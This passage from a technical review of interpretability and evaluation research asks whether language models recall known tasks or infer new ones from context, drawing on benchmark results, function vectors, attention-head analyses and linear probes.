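ARC-AGI-3 hides its rules, whereas CL-bench (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supplies new rules and knowledge in the prompt and requires the model to apply them. Experts wrote 500 such contexts, averaging about 10,000 tokens, with 1,899 tasks. They invented some of the material, such as the legal system of a fictional country. In other contexts they altered real material, much as counterfactual tasks do, and they took the rest from very recent or specialised sources. Contexts of this last kind are the least certain to be new, because a model may have been trained on the source. When the researchers removed the contexts as a check, the model they tested solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

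This check rules out answer recall for nearly all the tasks, but not task retrieval. A model can't know the laws of an invented country, but it may well have learned how to apply a statute to the facts of a case. Dou and colleagues similarly write that the model uses its own reasoning abilities on new knowledge. Most of CL-bench therefore tests whether a model can combine a stored procedure with new material. One of its four categories comes closer to inference, because the model has to find a law in a set of data or work out how a simulated system behaves. Ten leading models solved 11.8% of those tasks on average, compared with 17.2% of all tasks. GPT-5.1 had the best overall score, 23.7%.

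These figures look worse than they are because an answer must meet every requirement on a list that averages about 17 items. A model that independently met each of 17 requirements 90% of the time would meet all of them only 17% of the time. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, found that GPT-5.1 met 76% of individual requirements but solved only 22.6% of tasks. In tasks where it missed just one requirement, about three quarters of the misses concerned local rules about the answer rather than facts. For instance, a manual may require the exact label "Sequence_Gap_Warning" when an event number is missing from a log. A model that reports the gap in ordinary words fails the task even if it has understood most of the new system.

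Zhong and colleagues had the model first list all such rules in the context, then write an answer and check it against the list. This raised GPT-5.1's score to 28.1%. When told to look for the local rules, the model could find nearly all of them, so most of the failures were not failures of comprehension. Some may be a mild form of retrieval, in which the model writes the kind of answer it usually writes. To find out, a tester would have to check whether the wrong answers follow the ordinary convention, as the answer 89 does for 27 + 62 in base 9.

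GPT-5.1's results on CL-bench are a poor guide to what current models can do, because GPT-5.1 is about a year old and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly between March and September.

### What a high score establishes

A high score on ARC-AGI-3's hidden games is strong evidence that the model did not recall the solutions. The semi-private games might have leaked, since OpenAI's models had been playing them since March. But Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.56% on the fully private games, which entrants' systems play offline, so high scores are possible without a leak.

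The evidence for inference rather than recombination is weaker because of how the games were designed. People had to be able to solve them without training, so the designers built them from things everyone knows and made the later levels difficult by combining what the earlier ones teach. A model that has learned about the same things can combine them too. If K contains path-finding, combat and patrols, and allows a model to join them, then Astra recombined when it solved the maze game. Games with wholly unfamiliar parts might rule this out, but they are much harder to make than new combinations of familiar parts, and people might not be able to solve them either. A game with no regularities would leave nothing to infer, like the arbitrary multiplication tables in the experiments on groups.

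A low action count doesn't show whether a model inferred a game's rules or already knew them, because a player who already knows a game also needs few actions. The foundation estimates the fewest actions each game takes once a player understands it. People's best first attempts take more actions than that because they have to explore. If a model came close to the minimum on its first attempt, in a game whose rules nobody could guess from the opening picture, it would probably have known something about the game beforehand. Comparing Astra with that minimum would therefore be more informative here than comparing it with the typical person.

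Training on lookalike games is the hardest explanation to exclude, because the developers of the leading models don't publish their training data. The foundation made the format public in July 2025, when it released three preview games, more than a year before Astra took the test. Like the small transformers trained on many tasks, a model trained on enough varied games could learn a general method for the whole family and then play hidden games without retrieving any particular one. It could really learn new games of this type, but its score would be little evidence about other types of task. ARC Prize cautions that the games are deterministic, with fixed goals, and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will require new ideas instead. The first results on such a test will be the most useful evidence of inference, because developers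 will have had the least time to train on anything like it.

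## What does a function vector show about the task a model is running?

Behaviour alone often can't show how a model arrived at a task, so some researchers look at its activations instead. A function vector is meant to capture the information that demonstrations of a task, such as giving antonyms, add to those activations. Researchers compute the vector from prompts with demonstrations, then add it to the activations on a prompt without demonstrations. If the model then gives antonyms, the vector contained enough information to make it perform the task.

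### How to build a function vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, concentrated on attention heads because these move information between positions. For the antonym task, their procedure works like this:

1. Give the model many prompts that contain antonym pairs and end in a new word, and keep the ones it answers correctly. Record the output of each head h at the last position, and average it over these prompts. Call the average āₕ.
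2. Shuffle the answers within a prompt, so that it reads hot → dry, wet → small, big → cold, tall →. The model now usually gives "short" a lower probability.
3. Run the shuffled prompt again, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. The head's effect is the change in the probability of the right answer:

   effect of h = p(short | shuffled prompt, output of h replaced by āₕ) − p(short | shuffled prompt)

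A head's effect is the increase in probability, so a rise from 0.05 to 0.12 is an effect of 0.07. Todd and colleagues averaged each head's effect over many prompts and tasks and selected the heads with the largest averages, which in GPT-J were 10 of 448. The function vector, v = Σ āₕ, is the sum of the selected heads' average outputs on the antonym prompts. They then gave the model a new word without any examples and added v to the residual stream at the last position, about a third of the way through the layers.

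Steps 2 to 4 are a form of causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through one component. The method uses the same selected heads for every task, and only their average outputs differ between tasks.

The results for six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and translation into French, were:

| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
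|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion weights) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures include only questions that the model answered correctly with ten proper demonstrations, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. Prompts without examples are the harder test, because a model can partly recognise a task from shuffled pairs. On 34 further tasks, the vectors brought GPT-J to 46.1% accuracy and Llama 2 to 74.2% without examples.

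The vectors also work in ordinary prose. GPT-J almost never completed 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means' with the opposite of x, but it did so 67.7% of the time when given the antonym vector. When given the translation vector, it continued "The word 'daily' means" with "tous les jours".

### Copying the whole state

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found a similar effect with a simpler procedure. Suppose a prompt contains Apple → Red and Lime → Green, and ends with "Plum →". They copied the model's entire middle-layer state at the last arrow, which they called a task vector, over the state at the arrow in "Corn →", a prompt with no examples. The model then tended to answer "Yellow". Since the first prompt never mentioned corn, the task vector could not simply contain the answer.

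Across 18 tasks and seven models, replacing the state at one position with a task vector kept about 80–90% of the accuracy that the models had with demonstrations. Without demonstrations or a vector, they reached only 10–20%. A function vector is instead added to the existing state and comes only from selected heads. The selection matters when the vector is added. When Todd and colleagues added the average of the whole state, GPT-J's accuracy without demonstrations rose only to 9.5%.

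Hendel and colleagues also gave models demonstrations of one task and the vector from another. When the demonstrations showed verbs in the past tense and the vector came from a task about "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. When the demonstrations showed "next letter" and the vector came from "convert to upper case", the model did the vector's task 77% of the time. So the model relies mostly on the vector, even when the prompt contains conflicting examples.

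### An instruction for the later layers

A function vector doesn't carry out the task. Adding it in the late layers has little effect, which suggests that the late layers need to process it. Todd and colleagues compare it to a function reference in programming, which identifies the procedure to run without containing it.

They also converted the vectors into rankings of vocabulary words. Words such as "lesser", "counterpart" and "negate" ranked highly for the antonym vector. But a vector rebuilt to match its top 100 words gave only 4.8% accuracy, compared with 48.2% for the original, so those words don't capture most of what makes the vector work.

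Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested 12 tasks on six models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and found that even vectors with over 90% accuracy mostly translated into unrelated word fragments. Nadaf also used the logit lens, which passes an intermediate state through the model's final output step to show which words rank highest. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, adding a vector produced the right answers, although the lens did not reveal them at any layer when the model ran without the vector. For capital cities, the gap was largest in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, where accuracy was 88% with the vector but the lens's top ten words included the correct answer only 5.6% of the time. A small neural network trained to read the states recovered some of the missing information in five of the ten cases.

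Nadaf concludes that the vectors carry instructions for a computation rather than answers. The word fragments support this, but the gap between steering accuracy and lens accuracy may come partly from the scoring. A steered answer counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the next few tokens, while the lens was scored only on the very next one. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's own prediction, so it would have shown a correct next token. Some of the "undecodable" answers may therefore have come a word or two later.

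### Adding and subtracting tasks

Todd and colleagues also asked whether vectors could be combined into new tasks. Take the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". One task is to copy the first item (Italy), another is to copy the last (France), and a third is to give the capital of the first (Rome). They calculated a vector for a fourth task, giving the capital of the last country:

last-capital = last-copy + first-capital − first-copy

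With this calculated vector, GPT-J gave the right capital 60% of the time, compared with 32% with ten demonstrations and 15% with a vector extracted from such demonstrations. The arithmetic failed for other tasks. When the task was to translate the last word into French, GPT-J was right 6% of the time with the calculated vector and 45% of the time with demonstrations.

If K contains the three simpler tasks and allows a model to separate and rejoin their parts, the successful case is recombination. But the researchers combined the vectors themselves, so the result shows that GPT-J's later layers can act on a combined vector but doesn't show that GPT-J builds one when it processes a prompt.

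### Vectors that last only one token

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, found that models represent the task intermittently over the prompt, rather than forming an idea of it early and refining it with each example. They tried to extract a task vector at several positions in prompts where every pair had the form "Q: hot A: cold", using Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion weights.

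The state at the colon just before an answer usually restored accuracy, and it restored more after more examples. States at the "Q", the colon after it, the line break and the "A" restored almost no accuracy on most tasks. Yet a linear probe could identify the prompt's task, out of 14, from any of these states with almost perfect accuracy. The probe's accuracy stayed high for tasks that shared a vocabulary, so it was not relying only on differences in the words.

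The information that identifies a task is therefore available for much longer than a vector that can start the task. Searching for the vector at the wrong token will fail even when the model can perform the task well.

The vectors also cover only part of the answer. When a prompt asked for a different operation on each of several words, a vector taken from the colon usually triggered only the first operation. Vectors for the later operations appeared at the commas between answers, but copying the states at the commas did not fully restore those operations.

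### Tasks that do not fit in one vector

Li and colleagues also found that models learned two tasks from examples, counting the fruits and counting the colours in a list of three words, without forming a good vector for either. The models became much better at both with more examples, but vectors taken after 32 examples restored less than half of that accuracy. The researchers suggest that counting requires the model to track intermediate results, which may not fit into a single state. Alternatively, the vector may contain what is needed but fail to restart the process.

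Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose a more specific limit. They conjecture that a task vector acts like one artificial demonstration, made by blending the real ones. In a simplified transformer, if the blended input is x̄ and the blended output is ȳ, the model's estimate of the task is the matrix

W = ȳx̄ᵀ

This matrix maps every input to a multiple of ȳ. Suppose the task is to swap upper and lower case, so W must map a to A and A back to a. Both outputs must be multiples of ȳ, so A = c·a for some number c. Applying W twice multiplies a by c² and must return a, so c is 1 or −1. The vector can therefore handle a two-way task only if the two items have identical or exactly opposite representations.

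Tests on a Llama model with 7 billion weights fit this prediction:

| Task | Ten demonstrations | Task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 100% | 91% |
| Upper to lower case | 100% | 99% |
| Swap the case in either direction | 100% | 55% |
| Copy the letter | 100% | 98% |
| Give the antonym | 83% | 73% |

On the swapping task, the vector led to the right letter but not reliably to the right case. The theory allows copying and antonyms as exceptions, because the paired items are identical in copying and opposite in antonyms. A simpler explanation for why they work is that each task is its own reverse (the reverse of "give the antonym" is "give the antonym"), so the vector only has to set one task.

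Taken literally, the theory rules out a task that Llama can do. If every output is a multiple of ȳ, the vector shouldn't be able to turn a into A and b into B either, unless A and B point along the same line, yet Llama did this with 91% accuracy. Llama must be using something the simplified transformer lacks, most likely associations between letters learned in training.

The failure on the swapping task also doesn't mean the task was new. Python has a built-in function that swaps the case of letters, so Llama's training text probably contained many examples of it. Llama performed the task perfectly from demonstrations, and only the attempt to capture it in one vector failed.

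Function vectors may also fail because of the type of output a task requires. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested two tasks about sentences such as "I do not call customer service often". The first was to find the negating word, "not", and the second was to find the part of the sentence that it affects. Vectors restored 80–90% of correct answers on the first task but at most about half on the second. The researchers suggest that this is either because answers to the second task can be several words long or because the models had not grasped the concept of a negation's scope, but the results don't show which explanation is right.

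### One task with several vectors

If a function vector represented a task in the abstract, different prompts for the same task should produce similar vectors. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested this in *Causality ≠ Invariance* on models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, using seven tasks in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice.

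The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Function vectors for the same task had a similarity close to 0 when one came from open questions and the other from multiple choice. Within one type of format, vectors for different tasks had an average similarity of 0.90 in the largest Llama model.

The format also affected what the vectors did. In one test, the prompt mixed antonym pairs with French translations and ended with "salty". Without a vector, the model favoured the start of the French word for salty.

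- The antonym vector from English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points.
- The one from French questions favoured the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French words for sweet.
- The one from multiple-choice questions mainly favoured an opening bracket, the first character of an answer such as "(a)".

Opiełka and colleagues then searched for heads whose outputs were similar whenever the task was the same, whatever the format, and added up those outputs to make concept vectors. A concept vector for antonyms raised the probability of "sweet" whichever format it came from. The heads used for concept vectors were almost entirely different from those used for function vectors, with no overlap among the top five in any model. But concept vectors could only strengthen a task that was already present, not start one on a prompt that gave no sign of it.

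Instructions and demonstrations also produce different vectors. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) built function vectors from instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". It replaced the original method's shuffled demonstrations with text that contained no information about the task. In the best models, these vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. Only four of the 20 most important heads for instructions were also among the top 20 for demonstrations in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, and seven in a smaller model.

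Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one. This suggests that they contain different information, although in some models adding the same vector twice helped about as much. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a shared representation.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, chose heads differently and found a task representation that instructions and demonstrations share. They looked for heads whose output translates into words that describe the task, such as "opposite" for antonyms. On average, instructions and demonstrations shared 73% of these heads. One head produced words like "cities" for the capital-city task with either kind of prompt, and words like "companies" when the task was to name a product's maker. Copying the heads' outputs into prompts without task information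 had similar effects whether the outputs came from instructions or demonstrations. This is better evidence than the 73% overlap, because the criterion for choosing heads was lenient. A head qualified if one of its top ten words matched a prepared list in a tenth of the prompts.

Nadaf found that an antonym vector from one wording worked just as well with other wordings, at about 74% accuracy in Llama 3.1. This may not contradict the results of Opiełka and colleagues, because all of Nadaf's wordings named the task, as in "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =". The vector may only have strengthened a task that the prompt already stated, which even a concept vector can do.

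Given these results, researchers can't reliably detect a new task by extracting a vector from an unfamiliar prompt and checking whether it resembles any in a library of vectors for known tasks. This method would label a known task as new if its format were unfamiliar, and it might miss a new task presented in a familiar format.

### How the demonstrations add up

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, examined how a model forms a function vector from individual demonstrations. They blocked attention so that the last position could see only one demonstration and the new input, and recorded the resulting vector vᵢ. They then found that the vector from the full prompt was close to a weighted sum:

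v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The sum and the real vector had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. On prompts without examples, the sum also restored most of the accuracy that the real vector restored.

The weights depend partly on how informative each demonstration is. Some prompts mixed ambiguous pairs, which fitted two tasks, with a few pairs that fitted only one. In a present-to-past task with ten demonstrations, the relevant heads gave 32% of their attention to the three unambiguous pairs when the model processed each pair separately, and 61% when later pairs could draw on earlier ones.

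A sum of this kind fits retrieval and learning equally well. In the Bayesian account of retrieval, each demonstration adds to the log-odds of one stored task over another, and a learning algorithm such as gradient descent also adds up contributions from individual examples at each step. Wang and colleagues used only simple, familiar tasks, and one clear example was usually enough to identify them.

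A better test would use a rule that no single demonstration reveals, such as the earlier rule of giving antonyms but repeating words that begin with a vowel. The pair hot → cold suggests giving antonyms, and up → up suggests copying. Adding the vectors for these two pairs should produce some mixture of antonyms and copying, without any information about when each applies. If a model follows the full rule and its vector is still close to the sum, the later layers must be working out the exception by other means. If the vector is far from the sum, the model has probably done more to combine the examples than adding up the stored tasks that each one suggests.

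### From a vector to a verdict

*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as successfully formed when the model performs about as well with the vector as with demonstrations, and better than with no examples. Such a vector shows that the model has condensed the task into a form that its later layers can use. As with the vectors in the small Markov-chain models, this doesn't show whether the model retrieved the task or inferred it.

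Both retrieval and inference could produce a function vector. Retrieval would produce one if the vector's numbers identify a stored procedure. Hendel and colleagues compare the task vector to the parameters θ of a function, as in a linear classifier that computes θ·x, and a model could infer such parameters from the prompt. For example, a model that fits a line to new points could store the slope in a vector, and a later layer could multiply the slope by the new input. The vector would work when copied into another prompt, even though the slope never appeared in training.

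Nadaf argues that function vectors redirect existing abilities, because they worked best on tasks that the models could already partly do without examples. The correlation is strong (0.72 to 0.87, depending on the model). But all 12 tasks were familiar, such as forming plurals and past tenses, so the correlation can't show what happens with an unfamiliar task. Easier tasks would probably produce better vectors even if the model were inferring them.

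A failed vector gives even less evidence about inference. It may fail because the task needs intermediate results, a long answer or a two-way mapping, or because the researcher chose the wrong token or layer. The choice of heads can also cause failure. Todd and colleagues ranked heads by their average effect across a set of familiar tasks, so a vector built from those heads would fail on an invented task if the model used other heads for it.

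None of these studies makes the needed comparison between vectors for known tasks and vectors for invented tasks of the same difficulty. The off-by-one sums of Ye, Jia and Ren come closer than most, but they were a case of recombination.

Alphabet shifts would be one way to make the comparison. Moving each letter forward by 13 places is a well-known way of hiding text online, while moving it by eight places is much rarer. Both tasks have the same form and one-letter answers. A researcher would first check that the model does both equally well from demonstrations, then rank the heads separately for each task, and finally test the vectors on letters that the demonstrations left out. If only the 13-place shift produced a working vector, and many other pairs of common and rare tasks gave the same result, a working vector would become evidence of retrieval. If both shifts produced one, the researcher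 would still have to find out what each vector encodes. Even the eight-place shift might be a recombination of known steps, since a model could repeat "next letter" eight times.

Such a test requires access to a model's activations, so outside researchers can run it only on open models. Most of the models in these studies have fewer than 30 billion weights, and the largest has 72 billion.

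## Do separate attention heads recognise a task and learn its mapping?

A function vector is the sum of the outputs of several attention heads, so it can't show what each head contributes. Other researchers have tried to sort the heads by what they do. If some heads recognised known tasks and others learned new mappings, a researcher could test for retrieval by checking which kind a model relies on for a given prompt.

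### Induction heads

An induction head, like the one in the small Markov-chain models, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If a text mentions "Marie Curie" and later reaches "Marie" again, an induction head raises the probability of "Curie".

In a prompt of labelled film reviews, every label follows the same text, such as "Sentiment:". At the last colon, an induction head attends to all the earlier labels, both "positive" and "negative". It can make both words more likely, but the matching colon doesn't indicate which one is right. With word pairs such as hot → cold, the head can't supply the answer for "tall", because "short" has not appeared in the prompt.

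Many researchers still believed that induction heads were the main mechanism of in-context learning. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs make up function vectors, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. To find induction heads, they gave each model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again, and measured how strongly each head attended from a repeated token to the token that had followed its first occurrence.

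The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common in seven models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. The two scores were still related, since function-vector heads in most models ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

Yin and Steinhardt then removed heads by replacing their outputs with an average, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations each. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy the most, especially in larger models. Removing induction heads also lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, but mostly because some heads scored highly on both measures. When they kept the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion weights lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top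 induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. The two kinds mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

Earlier studies credited induction heads partly because they used a different measure, which was how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Induction heads mattered more for that measure in models with over 345 million weights. Long texts repeat names and phrases, so copying helps a model predict them even if it learns no task.

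The balance between induction heads and function-vector heads also depends on how developers build a model. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) studied models that gain depth by duplicating layers during training or by running the same layers several times. Removing induction heads lowered these models' accuracy on prompts with demonstrations more than it lowered an ordinary model's, though function-vector heads remained important.

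### From induction head to function-vector head

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and kept getting stronger until the end of training. Many of them had started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the other direction.

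One explanation is that induction is a step towards the more complex mechanism. Another is that these heads implement both mechanisms, and dividing their attention between the two lowers their induction scores. Yin and Steinhardt note that the second explanation fits poorly with their finding that function-vector heads with low induction scores matter a great deal.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested whether induction heads are a stepping stone to function-vector heads by discouraging induction during training. They trained two models, each with a billion weights, on the same text, but one received no training signal from the roughly 32% of tokens it could have predicted by copying. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads reached an induction score above 80% during training, compared with one in the altered model. The altered model still developed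 function-vector heads. On 34 tasks that require generating an answer rather than copying one, it averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. Strong induction heads therefore don't seem necessary for function-vector heads to develop, although the weak ones that remained may have been enough.

Sentiment classification was an exception. The ordinary model scored 64.6% and the altered one 17.4%. But when all five demonstrations had the label opposite to the correct answer, the ordinary model scored 2.7% and the altered one 36.8%. The ordinary model had evidently been copying labels from the prompt. Copying may not be a mistake here, since five reviews labelled "negative" also fit the rule "always answer negative". But the results show that success at classification can depend heavily on picking up the label words.

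### Scoring heads for recognition and learning

*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, ICLR 2026) tries to separate identifying the label words from choosing the right one, using a method called task subspace logit attribution. A model has a vector for every word it can produce, and scores each word by the inner product of that vector with the model's final internal state. The vectors for "positive" and "negative" are the label directions, and the plane that contains them is the task subspace. Each head adds its output to the internal state, so the part of that output in the task subspace shows how the head directly affects the labels' scores.

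If a is the head's output, Pa is its projection onto the task subspace, and u is a label direction, then

recognition score = ‖Pa‖

learning score = a·(u_right − u_wrong) / ‖Pa‖

With several wrong labels, the numerator is the average over them.

Suppose the label directions have length one, with "positive" along the first axis and "negative" along the second. A head's output is (3, 1, 2), and the right answer is "positive". Projecting the output onto the plane of the two label directions leaves (3, 1), so the recognition score is √(3² + 1²) = 3.16. The learning score is (3 − 1) / 3.16 = 0.63.

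The paper gives the learning score's range as −1 to 1, but this doesn't match its formula. An inner product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the score's limit is the length of the difference vector, u_right − u_wrong. In this example that length is √2, or 1.41, and a head with output (3, −3, 2) reaches it. Dividing by the length would give the stated range and turn 0.63 into 0.45. The error probably has little effect on the results, because the paper only ranks heads within each dataset. With two labels, the division would scale every head's score by the same factor, but with more labels the factor can depend on which label is correct, which could change the ranking slightly.

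Other outputs reveal more serious weaknesses in the scores:

| Head output | Effect on the labels | Recognition score | Learning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 2) | Raises both, the right one more | 3.16 | 0.63 |
| (3, 3, 2) | Raises both equally | 4.24 | 0 |
| (−3, −3, 2) | Lowers both equally | 4.24 | 0 |
| (0.1, −0.1, 2) | Hardly affects either | 0.14 | 1.41 |

A head that suppresses both labels gets the same recognition score as one that promotes them, and a head with almost no effect can get the highest possible learning score, so the scores alone don't show what a head does. The experiments that remove or add heads are better evidence.

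### Removing and adding the heads

Yang, Cho and Inoue tested six models with 3 to 34 billion weights on seven classification datasets, using eight demonstrations. They selected the top 3% of heads by each score. In the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, removing the recognition heads cut the share of answers that were valid labels, correct or not, from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy collapsed. Removing the learning heads lowered that share by only about 10% but accuracy by about 30%, so the model still usually answered with a label but chose the wrong one more often.

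They also scrambled the letters of the example texts, so that there was no mapping to learn. Removing learning heads then had little effect on accuracy, while removing recognition heads still drastically reduced it. When they flipped the labels, removing learning heads raised accuracy. This result suggests that these heads had been carrying the flipped mapping from the demonstrations, and it is the best evidence that the heads use the pairing of inputs and labels.

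The researchers then built a function vector from each group of heads and added it to prompts without demonstrations. The recognition heads' vector brought accuracy close to its level with demonstrations. The learning heads' vector worked less well, except in the two Qwen models, where the two vectors worked equally well. The recognition heads' vector seems to have made the model answer with label words, and the model could already tell good reviews from bad ones. This result is good evidence of retrieval, but the ability to judge sentiment must have come from elsewhere in the model.

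When the task was to write a positive or negative film review, the learning heads' outputs generally worked better. In one example, Llama 3 repeated its instructions with the recognition heads' outputs but wrote a simple but suitable review with the learning heads' outputs. In Yi, the largest model, adding the outputs made the reviews worse.

A head's role can also change with the task. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) studied three Pythia models on tasks such as labelling a pair of digits A if their sum is above 7 and B otherwise. Some of the candidate function-vector heads supported the right label and others suppressed it. Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, though in some cases accuracy started only a little above 50%. One group of heads that suppressed right answers on a digit task supported them on antonyms.

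In one of Wang's six settings, removing either the supporting heads or the suppressing heads alone shifted the average preference for the right label, but removing both groups together left it unchanged. A group of heads can therefore matter even if removing all of them has no visible effect, which is a reason for caution about Yin and Steinhardt's finding that most induction heads are dispensable.

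### Do induction heads only recognise labels?

Yang, Cho and Inoue found that induction heads overlapped much more with recognition heads than with learning heads. On average, the top 10% of induction heads ranked in about the top 20% for recognition but only in the top 50% for learning. Removing induction heads also had much the same effect as removing recognition heads. They concluded that induction heads contribute mainly by recognising the label set.

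This conflicts with the results of Yin and Steinhardt, who could remove most induction heads from larger models with little harm. The results differ partly because the two teams measured induction differently. Yin and Steinhardt used random tokens, which test pure matching and copying. Yang, Cho and Inoue added up the attention that a head pays to the labels in a real prompt, so any head that attends to labels counts, however it finds them. Yang, Cho and Inoue also didn't exclude function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and they tested only classification, where the right answer is usually somewhere in the prompt.

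Their paper also wrongly says that Yin and Steinhardt found a strong overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt found little or no overlap between the top heads of each kind, only a correlation between the two scores. It is also unclear whether recognition heads are the same as function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt found function-vector heads only slightly deeper in the model than induction heads, whereas in the 32-layer Llama 3, the top recognition heads were at layer 26 on average and the top induction heads at layer 17. To resolve the disagreement, researchers would need to apply both induction measures to the same models and repeat the removals while leaving function-vector heads in place.

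More recent work suggests that some induction-type heads do carry the mapping. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied three models with 3 to 4 billion weights on sentences with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". About twenty heads in the middle layers record each sentence's class, such as pleasant or unpleasant, at the label that follows it. About ninety heads in the upper layers then compare the new sentence's class with these records and copy the labels whose recorded class matches. Gao and Gao describe these upper-layer heads as induction heads that match classes instead of tokens.

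They checked this by replacing one demonstration's sentence with one of the opposite class, which cut the odds of the right label by a factor of about 18. Most of this effect passed through the records that the upper heads use for matching. Replacing the sentence with another of the same class hardly changed the answer. Heads like these would probably score highly on attention to labels but poorly on random tokens, which have no sentiment to match. That might explain some of the disagreement between the two earlier papers.

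The computation was also spread across many heads. No head directly changed the log-probability of the answer by more than 0.2, and removing six of the heads that record classes had no more effect than removing six random heads from the same layers. A test that looks for a few specialised heads could miss most of a mechanism like this.

### Recognising labels is not retrieving a task

Yang, Cho and Inoue use "recognition" to mean finding the set of possible labels, which is much narrower than retrieving a known task. Film reviews, blood tests and electric charges can all be labelled "positive" or "negative", so a model that has found these two words still has to determine the task. Pan and colleagues define task recognition more broadly to include the inputs, which would distinguish a film review from a blood test.

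The same recognition heads also serve different tasks. In the Llama models, removing the heads selected on film reviews brought accuracy close to zero on two datasets about whether one statement follows from another, where the labels were words such as "true" and "false". Heads that work for both tasks can't by themselves show which one the model has retrieved. Puzzlingly, removing recognition heads did little harm when the researchers replaced the labels with numbers. They attribute this to the change of labels, but the labels also changed between the film reviews and the "true" or "false" datasets, where removing the heads did great harm.

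In Yang, Cho and Inoue's analysis, induction heads count mainly as recognition heads. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, the task recognition head identified a stored Markov chain, while the induction head was a sign of inference. A head's name therefore doesn't reliably show whether a model is retrieving or inferring.

The closest equivalent in large models may be the task-naming heads that Yang and colleagues found with both instructions and demonstrations. The team distinguishes these heads, whose outputs contain a name such as "capital city", from heads whose outputs contain the answer, such as "Tokyo". They suggest that the task-naming heads determine which fact about Japan the answering heads supply. A task name is better evidence of a known task than a list of labels, though a model might also use familiar words to represent part of a new task.

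Activity in learning heads doesn't prove that a task is new either. Yang, Cho and Inoue's method found learning heads on all seven of their datasets, which were public and covered familiar tasks such as judging sentiment. The learning score measures how far a head favours the right label, whatever the reason. According to Yang, Cho and Inoue, learning heads attend to the text that the model has to classify. A head that favours "positive" when the text is "I loved every minute" may be applying a stored idea of sentiment. Even in Gao and Gao's experiments, the models only had to rename classes they had already learned.

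A better score would subtract what a head contributes when the labels in the demonstrations are shuffled, as Wang did when selecting heads. The remainder depends on how inputs and labels are paired, which is necessary for inference but not enough to prove it. A researcher could also apply the earlier control for renaming, which compares sentiment with an arbitrary division of the same reviews. Heads that mattered only for the arbitrary division would be candidates for inference. None of these studies made that comparison.

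## Can a probe tell recall from inference?

Sorting attention heads by what they do has not shown whether a model already knew a task. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's whole internal state at one point in the text, so it doesn't depend on finding the right heads. If retrieval and inference affect that state differently, a probe might learn to tell them apart.

### How to train and test a probe

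To train a probe, a researcher runs a model on prompts with known labels, such as "recall" and "inference". The researcher records the residual stream h at one layer, usually at the last token of the prompt. The probe turns h into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

and training adjusts the weights w and the number b until p is near 1 for one label and near 0 for the other. The language model itself does not change.

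A perfect score on the training prompts means very little. Even a small model's state contains about a thousand numbers, so with only a few hundred prompts, some w will almost always separate them perfectly, whatever their labels. Researchers therefore measure accuracy on prompts left out of training.

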